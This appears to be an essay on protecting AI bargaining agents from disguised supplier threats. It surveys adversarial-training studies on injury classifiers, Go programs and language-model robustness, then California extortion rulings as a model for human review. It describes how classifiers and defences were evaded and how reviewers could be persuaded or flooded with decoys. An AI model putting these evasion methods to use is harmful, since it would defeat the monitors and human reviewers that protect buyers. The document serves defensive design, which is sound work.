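Madry and colleagues say that the first step is to define the attacks the model should resist, which means choosing *S*(*x*). For photographs, a convenient choice is the set of all versions in which no pixel has changed by more than a small amount. A computer can check whether an image belongs to this set, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat after such a change, so nobody has to relabel it.

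For a threat, *S*(*x*) should contain every proposal that puts the same pressure on the buyer. No measure of distance can identify these proposals, because changing one word can turn a threat into an offer, while a complete rewrite can leave the threat intact. Somebody therefore has to judge whether each rewrite is still a threat. The sets can also overlap, as they do for real and invented shortages, and training on wording cannot separate those cases.

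### Stories without injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried adversarial training on another concept with unclear boundaries, injury. Their system took three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no one got injured. A language model proposed sentences, and a classifier rejected any that seemed to introduce an injury. They counted as an injury anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death.

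They first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction. They then ran three rounds of attacks, each against a classifier trained on the earlier data.

| Source of examples | Training examples | Share that labellers called injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors working unaided | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3's paraphrases of the contractors' examples | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors using a rewriting tool | 4,904 | 62% |

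All of these snippets had got past a classifier, so by the labellers' judgment about 6,400 of the 18,910 were real failures and the rest were harmless text that the classifier had been right to pass. The researchers removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time, so any improvement had to come from the kind of example, not the amount of data.

The researchers then timed contractors as they looked for new failures. This is a rare direct measurement of how long it takes to find failures in a text classifier's learned concept.

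| Classifier | Minutes per failure without the tool | Minutes per failure with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After adversarial training | 44 | 26 |

Training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to break the classifier, both with and without the tool. Without the tool, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase was 1.5 to 3.5 times. But the tool cancelled most of the benefit. Contractors with it broke the trained classifier in 26 minutes, not much longer than unaided contractors needed to break the untrained one. A supplier's agent built on a language model could presumably use tools at least as good.

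On ordinary stories, the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious snippets both before and after adversarial training. A buyer who tested a threat classifier only on ordinary proposals might therefore be unable to tell whether adversarial training had made it harder to fool.

The classifier achieved these results with a very strict threshold. It rejected any sentence it rated more than about 0.18 per cent likely to be injurious, which excluded about a quarter of the harmless ones. This did almost no harm, because the other model could propose up to 100 alternatives, and readers liked the surviving sentences about as much as unfiltered ones. A buyer can't ask a supplier for 100 alternative offers and could hardly refuse a quarter of all honest ones. It would have to loosen the threshold, which would make it easier for suppliers to find ways of disguising threats.

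### Borderline failures and blatant ones

The failures that contractors found after training seemed a little milder. The worst of ten sampled snippets that got past the first classifier revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the worst that got past the last one only implied that someone's father had died. The same pattern would be encouraging for a threat classifier, because a threat that has to be very faint to pass may not put much pressure on the buyer.

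Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the project, published a more sober assessment in September 2022. A member of the team had used the rewriting tools for about 40 minutes to produce a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The trained classifier gave the sentence a 0.10 per cent chance of being injurious.

The contractors had missed failures like this partly because their instructions told them to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious. They therefore worked close to the borderline, and the training data included few blatant failures. A red team paid by the number of threats that get through is likely to produce faint threats for the same reason. It would be better to pay according to how much the buyer would lose by refusing.

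Redwood Research also suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' methods. Many contractors reused a few simple tactics, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. At an ordinary 50 per cent threshold, the classifier would still have passed more than 99 per cent of the tool-assisted rewrites set aside for validation. Training seems to have slightly raised the injury scores it gave to text that looked rewritten, enough to cross the strict threshold, without teaching it to recognise the injuries.

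The classifier had 304 million parameters, which was small even for 2022, and the researchers expected larger models to do better. They also said that, because they had made mistakes, they could not tell whether a better-run project would succeed.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a useful comparison because the rules determine who has won, so nobody has to label anything. Two players place stones on a grid and capture groups by surrounding them. The best programs have been far stronger than people for years. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary that beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs, in 97 per cent of games. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by exploiting the program's misjudgment of large ring-shaped groups of stones.

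From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. KataGo became immune to the original adversary, but the adversary began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's own training on selected positions, which had continued into 2024. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new program built on a vision transformer, a type of neural network that focuses less on local patterns than KataGo's, in case KataGo's local focus had caused the weakness. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

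| Program attacked | Search per move (visits) | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute relative to the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Trained on selected positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on selected positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 512 | 81% | 5% |
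| The same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Rows for the same program can refer to different adversaries. The last figure is high because the new program had little training, and because the total includes the cost of the original adversary. The additional training against the vision transformer took about 73 per cent as much compute as the program itself.)

New attacks beat every defence. Most still used ring-shaped groups, with variations that a human amateur would hardly notice, and an amateur can stop them nearly every time. The defended programs had learned to counter the examples they had encountered but not the general strategy. A threat classifier could fail in the same way, for example by learning to treat a claimed shortage of parts as suspect but not a claimed shortage of lorries.

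### What an attack costs when the last one is known

The percentages in the table include the compute used to train the earlier adversaries from which each new one started. An opponent that already has an attack needs much less compute to update it. The adversary that beat the May 2024 program in 75 per cent of games took 3,671 GPU-days in total (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), but 3,378 of these went into an adversary from the previous year. The update took the other 293, or 0.7 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo.

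On the other hand, most of KataGo's compute was used to teach it Go, not to make it resist attacks. The nine rounds of adversarial training added about 6,600 GPU-days. The adversary that then won 81 per cent of games took about 1,400 GPU-days to train, which is 5 per cent of the program's total compute but 21 per cent of the compute used for adversarial training.

In those nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. A buyer should therefore probably spend most of its adversarial training budget on the red team.

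The training did make attacks less reliable. The adversary's win rate fell from 81 per cent to 4 per cent when the program searched eight times as much per move, and training that adversary further had stopped helping. Another adversary still won 42 per cent of games when the program searched far more, but only after 7,337 GPU-days, including all the earlier rounds.

Results published since then do not settle whether a Go program can withstand a newly trained adversary. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined the two types of network and cut an attack's chance of success from 70 to 24 per cent. But they tested this on 24 games by the original adversary, and an attacker could train a new one. A Chinese news report from August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, quotes the champion Ke Jie as saying that people can still beat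 the top programs by playing like a fool.

Tseng and colleagues propose another remedy, training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this in a different two-player game. Agents trained this way were mostly harder to exploit than one trained alone, but a newly trained exploiter eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

### When both sides can lose

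Go is a zero-sum game, so whatever hurts the program helps the adversary. In bargaining, though, an attacker rewarded only for hurting the buyer might learn to wreck every deal, which no real supplier would want to do. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes this problem in games where the players share an interest. Ordinary adversarial training failed because the agents sabotaged themselves. Limiting the adversaries to behaviour that would be rational for some player exposed more realistic weaknesses. In a cooperative cooking game, for instance, one agent assumed the two players would always pass each other clockwise.

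A red team for a threat classifier should therefore earn what a supplier would. A disguised threat should count only if it leaves the supplier better off than its best honest offer would. The supplier's prize also limits how much the red team should spend on its search.

Language-model agents face the same pressure from opponents that adapt. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) compared eight strategic decision-making methods against an attacker that rewrote its strategy after each match. All eight did worse in the early rounds. The method that prepared by modelling other players stayed harder to exploit than the rest.

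### Attack and defence at larger scale

The injury classifier was a single small model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 14 billion parameters on tasks such as recognising spam. Their main attack was an automated search that added a short string of odd-looking tokens to a text. Without adversarial training, larger models were often harder to fool, but not on every task.

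Five rounds of adversarial training, with only 200 new attacked examples per round, cut the attack's success rate on several tasks from above 90 to below 20 per cent. More rounds brought it below 5 per cent, even though the researchers ran a new search against each trained model. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness.

These results look much better than the injury classifier's, probably because the attack was much narrower. The researchers trained the models against strings at the end of a text. When they placed the string nine-tenths of the way through instead, the larger models kept most of their robustness and the smaller ones kept less. When they placed it at the start, no model resisted well. A supplier that rewrites a whole proposal has far more freedom than an attacker who moves one string.

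Howe and colleagues also compared costs. For a model of a given size, suppose the defender spends *D* on adversarial training and the attacker has to spend *A* to succeed 2 per cent of the time. The two were related roughly by

*A* = *kD*^*s*,

where *k* is a constant and *s* was below 1 for every size of model. The attacker's cost therefore rises more slowly than the defender's.

Suppose *s* is 0.5 and an evading proposal costs 50 to find. The defender has to spend four times as much on adversarial training to double that cost to 100, the value of a successful threat against one buyer in the earlier examples. If ten buyers use the same classifier, the prize is 1,000, and raising the search cost to match it takes 400 times the original spending. A developer with many customers can divide that expense among them, but each new customer also makes the search more worthwhile.

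Size also helped the defender because, for the same amount of training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Attack still had the advantage over defence, but that advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues think defence might eventually take less compute than attack if this continues. The models they tested are far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so this may already have happened for the attacks they studied, but we can't tell from their data.

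### Fewer blind spots or different ones

A pessimist could read these results as evidence that training only moves a classifier's blind spots. Tseng and colleagues found a new kind of attack that beat KataGo after its developer had trained it on ring-shaped groups. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attackers to defeat 12 published defences. Some of these had been trained on attacks, and most had been published with near-zero attack success rates.

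Adversarial training appears to have removed some of a very large number of weaknesses without adding many, since attacks on newer versions mostly worked on older ones too. Snippets that fooled the final injury classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so Ziegler and colleagues concluded that most of the weaknesses had been there all along. In Go, each new adversary could usually beat all the earlier versions of the program too.

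The evidence therefore fits better with the view that adversarial training makes the search longer. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained an attacking and a defending language model against each other. Two adaptive attacks that write readable prompts succeeded 45.0 and 48.8 per cent of the time against the original model, and 7.2 and 10.0 per cent of the time against the trained one. The success rate of an attack that adds odd-looking strings fell less, from 61.6 to 25.3 per cent.

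Training deters an opponent only if it raises the search cost above what the threat is worth. If it doubles the average search cost in the earlier example from 50 to 100, as it doubled the contractors' time, it deters opponents for whom the threat is worth between 50 and 100. With a penalty of 2 for each detected threat, the cost rises from 148 to 298, so penalizing failed attempts lets training deter opponents with more to gain. Training would have little effect on an opponent that can search on a private copy of the classifier.

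Training may be more useful for limiting how often a disguise works. If a wording costs the supplier 298 to find and earns 100 per use, the supplier has to use it three times to make a profit. If the buyer discovers the trick after the second use and retrains the classifier, the supplier loses money, and the Go experiments suggest that learning to resist a known attack takes little compute. But the buyer may never discover the trick if the supplier lied about a shortage.

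The variety of the attacks also matters. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI trained an attacking model alongside many defending models. The more complex attacks appeared only later in training, so stopping early would have prepared the defenders mainly for simple ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender did well against it but worse against others.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a test of defences against hidden instructions, points out that a developer can train a detector on the attacks it missed, but the attacker can then run the same search against the new detector. The most robust systems in that test restricted where an agent could get the information it acts on, rather than trying to recognise malicious text. A bargaining agent could similarly accept delivery dates only from the contract and stock levels only from an auditor, so that no wording in a proposal could change either.

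### Labelling disputed threats

Searching for failures tends to produce examples that people disagree about. In the injury project, pairs of labellers disagreed on 0.39 per cent of ordinary snippets but 10.2 per cent of adversarial ones. Contractors were supposed to submit only snippets they believed were injurious, yet labellers agreed with them on fewer than half of the unaided examples.

Threats would be harder to label, as the disagreements among Smith and colleagues' annotators suggest. Suppose a supplier has renewed a contract every year and now says it will sell its capacity elsewhere unless the price goes up. This is a threat on the expected baseline, but it is tough, fair bargaining on the owed baseline, because the contract is ending. Adding more labellers can't settle the matter if they use different baselines.

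Ziegler and colleagues trained their classifier to treat snippets marked "Unsure" as injurious. That was sensible because rejecting a sentence did almost no harm, but a threat classifier trained the same way could learn to reject tough bargaining. If threats are rare, most of the proposals it rejected would be honest.

Adversarial training did not raise the injury classifier's false alarm rate on ordinary text, which was 25.5 per cent before training and 24.5 per cent after. But labellers rarely disagreed about those snippets, so we can learn little from the test about borderline ones. Training can also change a model's behaviour in cases where nobody has made a threat, as it did when Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on surrogate goals.

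The people who supply the labels may have a stake in them. A red-teamer paid for each missed threat gains by calling hard bargaining a threat, and a buyer's purchasing staff may be inclined to do the same. Ziegler and colleagues had two other contractors check each new failure in their final test, with a third to break ties. For threats, it would make sense for the checkers to include someone who has worked on the selling side.

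Developers could also write examples in pairs, with the same message under two contracts, so that it is a threat under one and an offer under the other. A classifier can't get both right from the wording alone, so it has to learn to read the contract. Where the labellers still disagree, the label could be "disputed", and the agent could abstain instead of refusing. The developers could also pay red-teamers for honest offers that the classifier refuses, as well as for threats that it passes. Each round would then show whether the classifier had begun to reject fair but demanding suppliers.

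## Human review: California courts and settlement demand letters

When labellers can't agree on a proposal and the agent abstains, a person may have to decide. Courts have long made such decisions, and California's have left a detailed record of their rulings on settlement demand letters. Before suing, a lawyer often writes to the other side offering to settle for a sum of money. Many of these letters are lawful hard bargaining, but some are extortion. The lawyers who write them can read every earlier ruling, so the courts face something close to an adaptive opponent.

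### When a demand becomes extortion

California's Penal Code defines extortion as obtaining property from someone who consents because of "a wrongful use of force or fear". The fear can come from a threat to injure a person or property unlawfully, to accuse the target of a crime, or to expose a disgrace or a secret. Anyone who sends a letter containing such a threat in order to extort money faces the same punishment whether or not the target pays.

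Two lawful acts can therefore combine into a crime. A supplier may report a buyer's tax fraud, and it may ask the buyer to pay an overdue invoice, but it may not offer to keep quiet about the fraud in return for payment. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), the California Supreme Court confirmed that this is a crime even if the accusation is true and even if the target owes the money. A baseline of what the target is owed doesn't easily explain this, since nobody is entitled to have a fraud kept secret. California's rule depends on the kind of pressure. According to Law360's *When Demand Letters Constitute Extortion In California* (2016), the most important distinction is between threatening a civil lawsuit, which the law protects, and threatening a criminal complaint, which is often improper.

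A threat to deliver parts late might not fit any of the Penal Code's categories, so a buyer can't simply copy the rule into a classifier. The cases are more useful as evidence of how people apply a rule about threats to senders who know the rule.

In each case, the recipient brought a civil claim over the threats, and the sender asked the court to dismiss the claim early under a statute that protects speech connected with litigation. That protection fails if the threats were extortion "as a matter of law", which means the sender admits it or the evidence proves it conclusively. A sender who wins has therefore shown only that the letter was not conclusively extortion. A classifier with such a strict test would raise few false alarms but could miss many threats.

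### Two letters that went too far

In January 2003 an Illinois lawyer, Dean Mauro, wrote to the dancer Michael Flatley on behalf of a woman who accused Flatley of rape, which Flatley denied. Mauro wrote that if Flatley did not settle by the end of the month, he would sue, send press releases to a long list of news organisations, and pass any evidence of tax, immigration or other offences to the authorities. On the telephone he demanded "seven figures" and said the story would follow Flatley wherever he performed.

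The California Supreme Court held that this was extortion as a matter of law. The threatened disclosures about tax and immigration were unrelated to the client's alleged injury, and their vagueness made them more frightening. Mauro argued that he could not have been threatening to accuse Flatley of rape, because his client had already reported it to the police. The court looked beyond the letter and found no sign that the police had acted on the report, which seemed intended only to make the threat more ominous. But the court limited its ruling to these "specific and extreme circumstances", and added that even belligerent negotiations that include threats to report a crime are not necessarily extortion.

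In *Mendoza v. Hamzeh* (2013), a more ordinary dispute before the California Court of Appeal, a lawyer accused his client's former manager of fraud and demanded damages of more than $75,000. He threatened to report the manager to state and federal authorities, and to tell the manager's customers and suppliers, if he wasn't paid. The court held that this was extortion as a matter of law, whether or not the manager had committed a crime or owed the money. The law firm Hinshaw & Culbertson's *Extortionate Demand Letter Not Protected by Anti-SLAPP Statute* reads the decision to mean that any threat to report a crime coupled with a demand for money is extortion. That rule is clearer than the Supreme Court's ruling, but hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's warning about belligerent negotiations.

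### Blanks in the complaint

Three months later, a different panel of the same court considered a more careful letter. The lawyer Martin Singer had written to Michael Malin, a restaurant owner, accusing him of misappropriating more than a million dollars from a business partner. Singer enclosed a draft lawsuit alleging that Malin had used company resources to arrange sexual encounters. The draft left the sexual partners' names blank, but the letter named a retired judge and enclosed his photograph. Singer wrote that there would be "no blanks" when he filed the lawsuit, and gave Malin five business days to resolve the matter to his client's satisfaction.

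The trial court called the letter extortion. Justice Suzukawa (2013) reversed that decision for the appeal court in *Malin v. Singer*. Singer had not expressly threatened to tell prosecutors or the public at large, and the embarrassing allegations were "inextricably tied" to the claim because they described how Malin had spent the money. Threatening to expose the judge wasn't extortion either, because the relevant parts of the statute protect only the target and his family. Malin's separate claims about computer hacking and wiretapping survived.

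A lawsuit is a public document, so if Malin refused, he faced much the same embarrassment as he would have from a press release. That makes the letter look like a better-disguised threat. But unlike someone who threatens to call a newspaper, the sender needs a real claim and must be seriously considering a lawsuit in good faith. If he files it, the target can answer the allegations in court.

### Threats spread over several messages

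In *Stenehjem v. Sareen* (2014), Stenehjem threatened to report Sareen to federal authorities for violating the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The demand containing the threat named no sum, but other messages between the parties included requests for money. The appeal court read them together and held that the demand was extortion as a matter of law, partly because the alleged offence was "entirely unrelated to any alleged injury" to Stenehjem.

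In the California Court of Appeal's *Falcon Brands, Inc. v. Mousavi & Lee, LLP* (2022), a threat developed over about a week. In October 2019, Amy Mousavi, the lawyer for a worker dismissed by a cannabis company, asked the company for $490,000, mostly for unpaid commissions. In the same email, she listed eleven allegedly illegal acts by the company without linking them to the demand, and said she would contact its merger partner if she got no answer by the next day. Three days later, she told the company she had informed the partner of the pay claim "without disclosing other issues" and planned to forward her letters the following Tuesday. After that Tuesday, she wrote that if the company wanted to settle, "now is the time".

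None of the emails openly offered silence about the alleged crimes in exchange for money. The company's lawyer said Mousavi had linked silence to payment on the telephone. According to Hinshaw & Culbertson's *When Aggressive Settlement Tactics Go Too Far*, the court paraphrased the emails as meaning that the company should settle now or its partner would learn of the alleged crimes the next week. The court held that the escalating threats had turned a legitimate demand into extortion. A classifier that read the emails one at a time could easily have passed them all.

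Mousavi did send the letters, and the partner sued to undo the merger. Yet the court held that the law protected this disclosure because she made it in connection with the planned lawsuit. She could therefore disclose the information despite the harm it caused, but she could not demand money for keeping quiet. For a bargaining agent, this is a reason to attach penalties to the threat itself rather than to what happens after a refusal.

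### A warning about Apple

*Flickinger v. Finwall* (2022), a California Court of Appeal case, reversed the parties' roles. Jason Flickinger, a homeowner who worked for Apple, had demanded $125,000 from a contractor over an unfinished renovation. The contractor's lawyer, Gordon Finwall, rejected the demand. He wrote that his client had walked out after concluding that Flickinger was probably laundering money obtained through his job, and that a lawsuit "may result in Apple opening an investigation". Finwall asked for no money, only that Flickinger drop the claim.

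The trial court found extortion, but the appeal court reversed the decision. The contractor's failure to obtain building permits was part of the dispute, and the allegation helped to explain it. The contractor said that Flickinger didn't want a public record of the spending. Finwall had also written to Flickinger's lawyer rather than to Flickinger, had discussed the merits, and had not threatened to report anyone to prosecutors. He said he meant only that Apple might hear of the allegations during a public lawsuit. The letter didn't stop Flickinger, who sued the contractor and won $169,000.

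The California Court of Appeal accepted that a lawyer may try to discourage a lawsuit by warning an opponent of what it could bring. This is close to Nozick's hard case, in which an employer announces a real consequence in order to influence a vote.

### Whether a published rule shows drafters where to stop

The law is now fairly clear in the easiest cases, and a lawyer who promises not to call the police in return for money is taking a serious risk. But some lawyers have still gone too far since the rulings were published. The lawyer in *Mendoza* sent his letter in 2009, three years after the Supreme Court's ruling, and Mousavi sent hers six years after *Mendoza*. These cases don't show how many other lawyers softened their letters because of the rulings.

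Reported cases are also a poor guide to how often disguised threats succeed, because a target who pays to keep a secret has a strong reason to stay out of court. Flatley, by contrast, refused to pay, and his lawyer reported Mauro to the FBI.

Mousavi's defence shows how people can use the details of a published rule to claim that it doesn't cover them. She argued that the Supreme Court's decision applied only to demands with features such as sham police reports and threats to tell the media, and that her emails had none of these. The California Court of Appeal instead considered the purpose of the whole exchange. A classifier that learned the Supreme Court's decision as a list of features would have been easier to evade than one that considered purpose.

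Courts disagree in close cases. In *Malin*, *Falcon Brands* and *Flickinger*, the appeal court reversed the trial court on whether the demand was extortion. The *Flickinger* court also rejected *Malin*'s reasoning. It required only that a threatened allegation be "reasonably connected" to the dispute, a looser standard than "inextricably tied", but thought the allegations about Malin's sexual partners failed even the looser standard. It worried that the stricter standard would lead lawyers to hide their real strategy from each other, which would make settlements harder to reach. It also conceded that disagreement is perhaps inevitable when each case depends on its own facts.

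The looser standard leaves room for disguised threats. Suppose a supplier is owed money and knows that the buyer has evaded customs duties on the parts. The supplier can't demand payment in return for silence, but it may be able to send a draft lawsuit alleging that the buyer withheld payment to hide the imports. If that is true, the customs allegation belongs in the case. If the supplier invented the connection, the letter is a disguised threat. A reviewer needs the shipping records to tell which it is.

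### What people can add

A human reviewer can ask for those records, call the supplier, and compare its answers with what it told other people. The evidence that settled Flatley's case came largely from outside the letter, in sworn accounts of telephone calls and the lack of a police investigation. An AI judge with the right access could do some of this, but people can more easily visit a warehouse or decide that an unusual case needs a kind of evidence nobody planned for.

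Courts are a slow form of human review. The time from the first threatening letter to the appeal decision was about two years in *Malin* and six in *Flickinger*. Courts also don't weigh one witness's credibility against another's at the early stage of these cases. A buyer's own reviewer could question both sides the same afternoon, but would lack a court's power to punish lies.

The other advantage is that lawyers can be punished for improper threats. Extortion is a crime, and California's professional rules forbid lawyers to threaten criminal, administrative or disciplinary charges to gain an advantage in a civil dispute. A lawyer who breaks these rules can lose the right to practise, a much greater loss than one failed settlement. The California Supreme Court cites the case of a Vermont lawyer who was convicted of extortion after he demanded $175,000 in a divorce and hinted that his client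 might report her husband to the tax authorities.

The direct penalty can be small, however. In *Mendoza*, the California Court of Appeal upheld an order for $3,150 in legal fees. If that were the sender's only cost when a letter failed, and $75,000 his gain when it worked, sending it would pay whenever the chance of success exceeded 3,150/78,150, or about 4 per cent. Even this exaggerates the deterrent, because the fees were for a frivolous attempt to dismiss the manager's lawsuit, not for the letter. (The lawsuit itself could still have led to damages.)

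The fee rules favour senders. As Suzukawa explains, a sender who gets the claim dismissed is entitled to legal fees, while a recipient who defeats the attempt gets them only if it was frivolous or meant to cause delay. Flickinger therefore owed fees to the lawyer he had accused of extortion. These rules discourage false accusations, but they also make it risky to challenge a well-disguised threat. A buyer that penalises suppliers for threats should let them appeal and compensate them for false alarms, but not so generously that reviewers become afraid to flag anything.

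### Reviewers can be persuaded

Questioning the sender also gives it a chance to win the reviewer over, and AI systems can be persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with language models, covering 19 models and 707 issues. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better prompts by up to 27 per cent. They estimated that the most persuasive combination would move opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

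In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 2,724 Americans talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model argued for the theory, belief rose about as much as it fell when the model argued against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and a later conversation that corrected the false claims reversed the increase in belief.

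Neither study tested trained reviewers of threats. A reviewer has a contract to consult and good reason to distrust the supplier's agent, so these figures may overstate the danger. They may also understate it, because both studies used models that are old by late 2026 and a reviewer has little time. A reviewer who handles 100 proposals in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, or about 14 seconds per claim if the supplier's agent makes 20 factual claims in one message. It would be safer to check only the claim on which the proposal depends, such as the shortage.

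### Flooding the reviewers

An opponent may succeed by keeping the reviewers busy, without persuading anyone. Suppose a company runs bargaining agents for many buyers and receives 10,000 messages a day. Its classifier escalates 5 per cent of them to people, and each person can review 100 a day, so five reviewers are enough. The opponent then sends 10,000 more messages, all written to look suspicious.

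| | Ordinary day | Day of the flood |
|---|---|---|
| Messages received | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Messages escalated | 500 | 10,500 |
| Reviewers needed | 5 | 105 |
| Share that five reviewers can read | 100% | 4.8% |

These decoys are much easier to write than proposals that evade the classifier, because they only have to trigger it. Ordinary offers worded as ultimatums might be enough.

One day of flooding can cause lasting delays. The five reviewers were already fully occupied, so they can't reduce the backlog of 10,000 messages. If they work through them in order of arrival, every new case waits 20 days, far longer than the three-day waiting period suggested earlier. A sixth reviewer would need 100 days to clear the backlog. In the meantime, the company has to decide whether its agents accept or refuse unread proposals.

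### Fees, deposits and queues

The company could charge a small fee for each message. At 0.05 a message, the flood would cost the opponent 500, which is more than the 100 a single successful threat is worth in the earlier examples but less than the 1,000 from a threat that works on ten buyers. Honest suppliers would also pay a total of 500 a day. A refundable deposit is fairer to them. Suppliers would deposit 2 for every escalated message and forfeit it if a reviewer finds a threat or an obvious decoy, so the opponent would risk 20,000. The company must hold each deposit until someone has read the message, because reviewers would reach only about 476 of the decoys on the first day. It also shouldn't keep the forfeited money, because it would then profit from calling honest offers threats.

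An opponent could avoid forfeiting deposits by sending decoys, which are honest offers written in alarming language. The company can make this expensive by treating every proposal as binding. Its agents can refuse offers with poor terms without review, so a decoy needs terms that a buyer would want, and the opponent has to honour it if a buyer accepts.

Rate limits work against a single sender. If the company lets each supplier send 20 messages a day, the opponent needs 500 accounts for its flood. That is easy when accounts are free, but if each new supplier must pay 10 for an identity check, the accounts cost 5,000. The reviewers can also take one message from each supplier in turn, rather than in order of arrival, so that a flood from one account mostly delays that account's own messages.

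Finally, reviewers can read the cases with the highest stakes first. They should judge the stakes from the contract, such as by the value of the deliveries affected, because an opponent could inflate any figure in the message. But small threats may then never reach a person. Suppose reviewers read a random 1 in 200 of the low-value cases and recognise every threat they read, while the unread cases pass. To make a threat unprofitable, the penalty then has to exceed 199 times what the threat is worth to the supplier. Few honest suppliers would accept a contract with a penalty that large for such a small demand, so the company may do better to have its agents refuse small, unscheduled surcharges automatically.
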